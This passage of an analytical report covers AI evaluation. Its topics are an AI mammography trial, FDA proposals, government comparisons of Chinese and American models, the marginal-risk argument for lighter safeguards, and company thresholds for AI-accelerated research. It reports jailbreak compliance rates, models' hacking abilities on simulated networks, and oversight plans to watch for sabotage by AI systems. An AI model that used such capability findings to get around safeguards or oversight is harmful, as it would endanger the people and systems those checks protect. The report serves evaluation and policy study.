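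The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this does not establish that AI prevents them. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. A simple calculation from those counts gives a 95% interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the researchers said the trial was too small to show superiority on this outcome.

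The evidence that AI-supported screening finds more cancer is stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, summarises the results:

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

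Sensitivity was also 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a statistically significant difference. Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have harmed the patient. The position paper counts this as a real gain because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable evidence, though data on deaths would be more convincing.

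The MASAI trial showed that one AI-supported procedure could replace double reading in a Swedish screening programme with much less work and no unacceptable rise in missed cancers. It did not show whether fewer women will die, or whether the result would hold with other software or in other countries. Because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States, an American clinic would save much less reading time, and the AI might improve detection by more or less than it did in Sweden.

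### Assessing an AI system like a physician

Generative AI will be harder to fit into any of these approaches, because one system may answer many kinds of medical question and give different answers to the same question. In a discussion paper issued on 18 August 2026, the FDA suggested a "competency assessment" loosely based on how physicians are trained and evaluated. A company would first test its device on benchmarks, then confirm in clinical use that it performs as intended. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA might demand more evidence for devices that act more autonomously or influence more serious decisions.

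The FDA asked for comments by 19 October 2026 on the paper, which is neither draft guidance nor policy. A regulator that adopted the idea would have to choose a pass mark. It could require the device to do as well as a group of practising doctors, or set a fixed minimum score, as medical licensing exams do. With a fixed score, a device could not pass merely by resembling a weak earlier device or outperforming poorly chosen doctors, but the regulator would need to know how many errors a device can make and still be safe for patients.

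## Rival models: government comparisons and the marginal-risk argument

AI developers publish scores that compare their new models with competitors', but they choose the tests and usually run them themselves. Since 2025, two public bodies have also run rival companies' models on the same tasks: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Much of this work measures how far Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading American models.

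How a model compares with its rivals matters for safeguards as well as for competition between countries. Several companies have argued that a model needs fewer safeguards if people can already get the same capability elsewhere, and some have written versions of this argument into their safety policies.

### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests,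 compared with 8% for the American models.

The size of the gap depends on which model is used for comparison. That December, CAISI (2025) published a table of scores on eight performance benchmarks. DeepSeek V3.1 scores lower than GPT-5 on all eight, but higher than gpt-oss, the one open-weight American model in the table, on six.

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks:

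| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

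CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek reported that the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

The first three rows account for most of this disagreement. On the other tests, V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. DeepSeek had not reported results on those three benchmarks, and two of them use questions that are not public. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known tests, in which case the hidden ones measure its ability more accurately. Or the model may really be weaker at these particular tasks, and CAISI's set of tests gives them a lot of weight. CAISI weights its five domains equally, so the single puzzle benchmark counts as much as the three mathematics contests together. CAISI committed to the tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them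 to suit the outcome, but this doesn't show that it picked the right ones.

The settings were reasonably fair to DeepSeek. CAISI ran the model on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, gave all the models the same agent software and comparable budgets, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check for mistakes. Small choices in the setup can still affect scores. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese company, mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt the developer supplied.

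CAISI's position gives some reason to suspect bias toward American models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced its 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI has also published results that don't support that claim. In 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper to use than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, after finding in 2025 that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. Its estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking ability also matches a British estimate.

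Private testers can get a different ranking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a trial by an Israeli security firm in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in a set of web applications. The best of five closed models found 86%. With 14 flaws in each test environment, that is a difference of one flaw. The firm tested no Anthropic model and ran all the models inside its own product, so the result mainly shows which model worked best there.

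### The British estimate for hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

It used two kinds of test. The first were 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second were simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

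V4 Pro did worse than the headline range suggests. On the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier for hacking even when it was new. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests, and it cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

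UK AISI warns that its figures can't be used to infer anything about other capabilities. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show why, since the model matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at hacking but only GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall. Reports often miss this distinction. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimates how far the later GLM-5.3 lags in hacking alone, but Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* presents the estimate as a gap "in intelligence".

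### Converting a score into months

CAISI first puts the models on one scale, using a simpler version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index that gives every task the same slope. It then rescales the capabilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so:

Ratio of odds = 10^((1,260 − 800) / 400) = about 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

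To express a score gap in months, an evaluator finds an older model with the same score and counts the time between the two releases. If no older model has exactly that score, the result depends on which one the evaluator chooses. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). The lag is more than eight months counting from GPT-5, which Kimi had passed, but five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which still scored higher.

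Epoch uses the second kind of count. For each day from January to May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the older model's, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, or about seven months of frontier progress at the index's recent rate of about 14 points a year. The estimated lag on this one index therefore ranges from four to seven months, depending on how it is measured.

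The four-month figure is the least suitable for deciding on safeguards, because it is based on counting the open model as caught up when there is no significant difference. Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger, partly because companies with closed models do not always release their best ones.

The estimated gap also depends on which models are compared. *How far behind are open models* measures the gap by when models reach given scores. In a discussion of the paper, one reader calculated that V4 Pro trailed by five months when compared with models from November 2025, and by eight or nine months when compared with Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro.

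A lag in months is still easier to interpret than a gap in raw scores. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Whether 3% is a large lead depends on how quickly scores on that benchmark rise.

These figures all describe the past. A developer that matches an eight-month-old model today may take longer than eight months to match today's leader if the leader has made an unusually large advance or the follower loses access to chips.

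### The marginal-risk argument

A company can use such a comparison to argue for lighter safeguards:

1. People can already get an equal capability from another model or tool.
2. Releasing this model therefore adds little risk.
3. The model therefore needs fewer safeguards than it would if it were the first of its kind.

Each step needs an extra assumption. The second step follows from the first only if the people who would misuse the model could use the alternative just as easily, cheaply and reliably, and if the alternative will stay available. A model that people have already downloaded will stay available, but a company can restrict or withdraw a closed one. The third step assumes either that the existing risk is tolerable or that the drawbacks of the safeguards would outweigh the small reduction in risk.

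The marginal-risk argument became prominent in the debate over whether companies should release open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues objected that studies of misuse often showed that an open model could help with something harmful but did not compare that help with what a search engine or a closed model would provide. They proposed that researchers identify the threat, assess the existing risk and defences, look for evidence of additional risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state their assumptions. They found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps.

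This method for assessing evidence does not establish the third step of the companies' argument. A researcher who follows it might well find a large marginal risk. A study that never measured the added risk has not shown it to be either large or small.

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, applied similar reasoning in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models but recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

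### Competitor clauses in company policies

Companies then extended the reasoning from open models to their competitors' releases. They revise their policies often, so the date of each clause matters.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might reduce the safeguards it required if another developer released a model with high-risk capabilities without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that reducing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

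The last condition is useful when the competitor has fairly good safeguards. It is very weak when the competitor has released an open-weight model, because users can remove that model's protections and almost any safeguard would then be stronger.

Meta put the comparison into the definition of its highest risk level. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if the company could not reduce the risk. On a literal reading, the first company to build such a model would have to stop, but a second could continue because its model would not be unique. A regulator could avoid this result by comparing every model with tools that do not use AI.

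Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that case, and it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

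A separate argument from the one about release holds that a company that stops while others continue gives up its influence without making the world safer. This has some force, but it depends on how large a lead counts as significant and over whom. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best model was two points behind OpenAI's in September 2026, so a lead of several months over Chinese developers would not be enough if Anthropic also had to lead its American competitors.

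The same problem arises for countries. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American companies' lead over authoritarian regimes limits how far they can slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. If no one fixes a number in advance, people can call any measured lead too small.

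### Objections and replies

Small increases can add up over a series of releases, as the earlier example of five models showed. Companies can also use one another as an excuse. Suppose two companies have equally capable models without safeguards, and 100 people want to use one for an attack. Together the models make all the attacks possible, but each has a marginal risk of zero because all 100 people could use the other. Each company can therefore truthfully say that restoring its own safeguards would stop nobody, even though restoring the safeguards on both models might stop most of the attackers.

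OpenAI's conditions make it harder for companies to weaken safeguards in response to one another, because OpenAI must wait until a competitor has actually released a model and must then keep stronger safeguards than that competitor. If every company followed that rule, none could be the first to weaken its safeguards, but one careless developer could still lead the others to weaken theirs. Anthropic's 2024 wording was looser because it also covered competitors that were about to pass a threshold, so two companies could each weaken safeguards by predicting that the other would pass it. Only a rule that binds every company would adequately address this problem.

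The most common mistake is probably to treat a capability as available when it is not equally accessible or reliable. CAISI and UK AISI tested closed American models with some safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do. If a company cited those scores to show that the public already had such a capability, it would be relying on versions the public cannot use.

Reliability differs too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model then about to become open-weight, completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. All three can do the task, but an attacker would much rather have one of the closed models. On another benchmark, Kimi K3 produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in none of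 the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

An attacker could compensate for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. If the true rate is 10%, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. This works best when failure has no consequences, as in the simulated network, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the rate well, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

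Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate abilities. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, the security company Semgrep reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% at detecting one common type of flaw, against 37% for Claude. But Semgrep's co-founder said that no open-weight model came close to Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable hacking model, at turning flaws into working exploits. He also found that the harness, the software around the model, made more difference than the choice of model.

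### Forecasting when a capability will be openly available

The lag between closed and open-weight models is most useful to an overseer as a forecast. UK AISI calls it "preparation time", the period in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. If a closed model first shows an ability in January and the lag remains 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model should have it between May and August.

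Forecasts of when open models will catch up could easily be wrong. UK AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By late July, Kimi K3 had already completed one of UK AISI's simulated attacks, though far less reliably than the leading models. Overseers should therefore forecast each dangerous ability separately, decide in advance what success rate counts as having it, and test open models when they are released.

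A forecast of capability does not predict harm either. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls arguing that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos with little public sign of the predicted disaster. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October made him more nervous. He still largely stands by his view but concedes that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies secure software.

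The same lag can support arguments for and against strict safeguards. A company may say that strict controls are pointless because an open model will have the capability in six months. But defenders could use those six months to repair software, unless the company releases the capability without controls today. The case for weaker safeguards is much stronger once an equally reliable open model exists, though it still depends on whether the risk that model created is acceptable.

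## Company safety frameworks: improvement over a past year

A threshold defined relative to rival models moves as those models improve. Some company safety policies use a past year as the reference instead. OpenAI, for example, asks how much a model helps a beginner compared with the tools of 2021, and how much faster its own research goes than in 2024. This reference stays fixed, but hardly anyone still works as people did in those years, so the company has to estimate what they could do then.

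### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The Critical level has no such baseline and covers, for instance, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat.

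OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement use 2024 as a baseline. A model reaches the High threshold if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to "those researchers' 2024 baseline". It reaches the Critical threshold if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a "generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and this pace is sustainable for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

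This wording comes from version 2, dated 15 April 2025, and may change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI has a separate, overlapping *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice.

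Anthropic has already changed its reference. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers are twice as productive. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the first.

By November the policy no longer relied on those dates. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic compares that pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for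 a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

Google DeepMind has used the phrase "relative to existing tools", which gives no date. If "existing" means available when the company tests the model, the baseline changes as new tools come out.

| Threshold | What the company compares | Reference | Required change |
|---|---|---|---|
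| OpenAI, biology, High | Help to novices | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Researchers' work | The same researchers in 2024 | Equal to a good assistant for each |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Time to improve a model by a generation | Progress in 2024 | One-fifth of the time, for several months |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pace of AI progress | 2018 to 2024 | Twice as fast |
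| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pace of AI progress | Expected pace without AI's help, and the fastest extended pace without it | Twice as fast, with AI a substantial cause |

### Why a date helps, and what it costs

Comparing against a fixed date keeps small yearly gains from going unnoticed, as in the earlier example of five models. If a company's research gets 40% faster each year, a rule that requires safeguards when the pace doubles would first apply in 2027 if the pace is compared with 2024's, but would never apply if it is compared with the previous year's.

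The conditions of a fixed baseline year become hard to recreate as time passes. To test what novices could do with the tools of 2021, a company can give a control group a search engine and textbooks and forbid chatbots. But search engines now produce AI answers, many web pages contain AI-written text, and the participants may have learned some of what they know from a chatbot. These differences help the control group and make the new model's contribution look smaller than it would have in 2021.

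The 2024 baseline is even less clean, because OpenAI's researchers already used AI then. The wording also refers to "those researchers", but someone who joined in 2026 has no 2024 baseline at OpenAI. For the others, OpenAI has to rely on memory or on proxies such as the amount of code they wrote, unless it recorded their output at the time.

Even the time between model generations depends on which dates one uses. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement and says that a fivefold speed-up might reduce it to four weeks, which implies that the original step took about 20. That matches the 19 weeks between the full release of o1 in December 2024 and the release of o3 in April 2025. However, OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December. The step could therefore be measured as anywhere from 2 to 31 weeks, and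 a fifth of that is between three days and six weeks.

The online essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework has no working definition of a generational improvement, no way to decide when two improvements are equivalent, and no number for "several months". It proposes an absolute test instead, under which development would stop when a model's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. That would be easier to check, but a time horizon measures what a model can do by itself, so it could miss a large speed-up from people and models working together.

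In the biology thresholds, the word "meaningful" is vague. Raman and colleagues proposed in 2025 that thresholds specify a number of percentage points over a baseline. Outsiders can then check whether a company has followed its own rule, but the choice of baseline matters more. Suppose the limit is 10 points and 5% of novices succeed with the old tools. If 16% succeed with a new model, it adds 11 points and crosses the threshold. But if the company gives its control group unusually good written instructions and 9% succeed, the same model adds only 7 points and stays below the threshold.

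### Estimating the pace of research

Thresholds for the pace of research need a way to measure progress. One method has three steps:

1. Score a series of models on a single scale and plot the scores against time.
2. Fit a line to the points from the reference period and another to the recent ones.
3. Divide the recent slope by the earlier one.

If scores rose by 12 points a year in the reference period and have risen by 24 points a year since, the pace has doubled. If they had risen by 16 points a year in the reference period, the same recent progress would be only a 1.5-fold acceleration.

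METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used this method among others. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's data for about 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. The earlier period used for comparison ran from March 2024 to October 2025.

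The measured acceleration depends on the method and on which models are included. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical report published with the model) gave a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders who see only public models would therefore tend to underestimate the acceleration.

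METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is. An earlier reference period could have the same effect. In Ho and colleagues' data, progress across the field sped up sharply after April 2024, so a policy that used the earlier rate as its reference would have recorded a near-doubling by 2025, before AI was contributing much to research. Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up came mainly from causes other than AI's contribution to research. A company that measures progress against a past year therefore still has to work out what caused any speed-up it finds.

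The index may overstate the real improvement because it consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, which are easier to train on than open-ended work. Saturated benchmarks, however, could cause it to understate the improvement.

### More computing power or better tools?

More staff and more computing power both speed up research. To find AI's contribution, an evaluator has to estimate how fast the work would have gone with the same people and computers but without AI. A simple model shows why this is difficult:

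Research output = AI factor × compute^a × staff^(1 − a)

The AI factor is how many times as much the same people and computers produce with AI's help. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, represents how much the research depends on computing power. Suppose that a company's output doubles in a year when its computing power also doubles and its staff stays the same. Then:

AI factor = 2 / 2^a

| Value of a | Rise in output from compute alone | AI factor needed to explain the rest |
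|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 1.19 |
| 1 | 2.00 times | 1.00 |

The same doubling could have happened whether AI doubled the company's output or did nothing. If a is 0.5 and the staff has also grown by half, people and computers account for a 1.73-fold rise, which leaves only a further factor of 1.15 to attribute to AI. Even that may not all be due to AI, since it includes the effect of anything else the formula leaves out, such as better training data or a good idea that someone had without AI's help.

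The causes are also hard to separate because they interact. A company that buys more chips may use some of them to run more AI assistants for its researchers, and an evaluator could credit the resulting progress to either the chips or the assistants.

Anthropic's figures are somewhat easier to interpret than this example, because its threshold concerns how fast models improve. Training compute was already growing during the reference period, so it can explain an acceleration only if it has begun to grow faster. METR is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

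If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. A threshold that required AI alone to double the pace would therefore be further away than Anthropic's, which requires a doubling from all causes, with AI as a substantial one. OpenAI's Critical threshold, a fivefold speed-up, would be much further away.

### Asking researchers and running trials

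A company can also ask its researchers how much AI helps them. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up is different from the company's.

Suppose a researcher spends half of their working time writing code, and AI makes that half 12 times as fast. Work that used to take two days now takes one day plus a twelfth of a day, so the researcher is about 1.85 times as fast overall. The overall speed-up could not reach 2 unless the other half also got faster, however good the AI became at writing code.

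The same arithmetic limits what one can infer from how much code a company writes. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, has tried to estimate Anthropic's speed-up from its code output. A reader commenting on his essay calculated that if half the original work was something other than coding, and every project still needed the two in the same proportion, code output could at most double. A larger increase means the proportions have changed. Researchers may be using code to replace slower kinds of work, which would be real progress, or they may be testing many more ideas and finding good ones about as often as before.

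METR tested people's impressions directly in a randomized trial published in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, yet afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. This is good evidence that people can misjudge even the direction of AI's effect on their speed. The trial is poor evidence about AI in 2026, because it covered a small group using the tools of early 2025.

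METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and more programmers, and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most.

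The problem of the dated baseline also arises here. A randomized trial is the best way to separate AI's effect from other causes, but it needs people who will work without AI, and they become harder to find as the effect grows.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which measures who does the work rather than how fast it goes. By its ratings, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

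Rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise, unless the raters became more generous over the six months. But the rise cannot be converted directly into a speed-up. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the company would work at most 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If Claude led none of the work but helped every researcher with all of it, the index would be zero and the speed-up could be much larger.

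Employees told METR that most of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The index is therefore more useful to overseers as a sign of how much work AI does without a person directing it. That affects how likely people are to notice a mistake or sabotage, even if the pace of research has not changed.

### From below the threshold to above it

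Anthropic has found its threshold harder to apply as its models have improved. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, AI R&D-4, which concerned the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But it said that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

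METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from that month and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One reason was that the report used a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before being able to automate it fully. The later threshold, based on the pace of progress, addresses the second objection.

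In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

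"Less than a factor of 2" is accurate for 1.97, but it doesn't show how close the company was to the threshold. No available method can measure the pace to within 0.03, and METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well above and below the threshold.

In September, Anthropic reported in its Claude Opus 5.5 system card that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in the card a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from her colleagues' later assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

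Then, on 10 November, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not believe that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

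It is reasonable to allow a decision based on expectation, because benchmark scores measure models that already exist, and a trend in scores shows a speed-up only after the research behind it has finished. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. If faster research leaves less time to prepare safeguards, waiting for a statistically clear doubling could defeat the purpose of the threshold.

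But such a decision is very hard for anyone else to check. Anthropic now compares the pace it expects in the future with the pace it would expect without AI, so both figures are estimates. Anthropic does not specify in its filing which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

The forecast also depends on a feedback loop in which better models speed up research, which in turn produces better models. The loop could weaken if good ideas become harder to find, or if experiments have to wait for computers or data. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck large enough to stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

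### Who makes the judgment

OpenAI and Anthropic each choose the reference, run most of the measurements and decide whether their own threshold has been crossed. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation that the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders. Under Anthropic's policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

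Some self-assessment is unavoidable, because only the company has the scores of its unreleased models and knows what its staff and computers are doing. Anthropic also deserves credit for letting METR examine sensitive data and publish criticism in 2026, and for then announcing that it had met its own threshold.

However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR could not publish it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access and accepts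 free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The company's control over the baseline is probably a bigger weakness than its control over the measurements. An outside reviewer can recalculate 1.97 from the company's data, but cannot say whether it is too high if the company may later choose another baseline. Anthropic replaced its 2018 to 2024 baseline with an imagined pace without AI. This may well be an improvement because it is closer to what matters, but outsiders mostly cannot look up the new baseline, whereas they could look up the old one. A company could make such changes more credible by publishing the baseline rate before it measures the new rate, and by reporting results against both the old and new baselines for a year or so.

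The company also decides what happens after a threshold is crossed. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. Its policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company intends to produce a separate policy on the pace of development. That policy was due about two months after Anthropic announced that its research was accelerating past the threshold.

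## Virology: beating experts on a test and helping novices in a laboratory

OpenAI's biology threshold concerns how much a model helps novices, but much of the evidence about models' biological knowledge compares them with experts. AI models have outscored the typical specialist on a test of practical virology problems since 2024. But in a large laboratory trial published in 2026, novices with access to leading models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices with only the internet.

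### A test written by virologists

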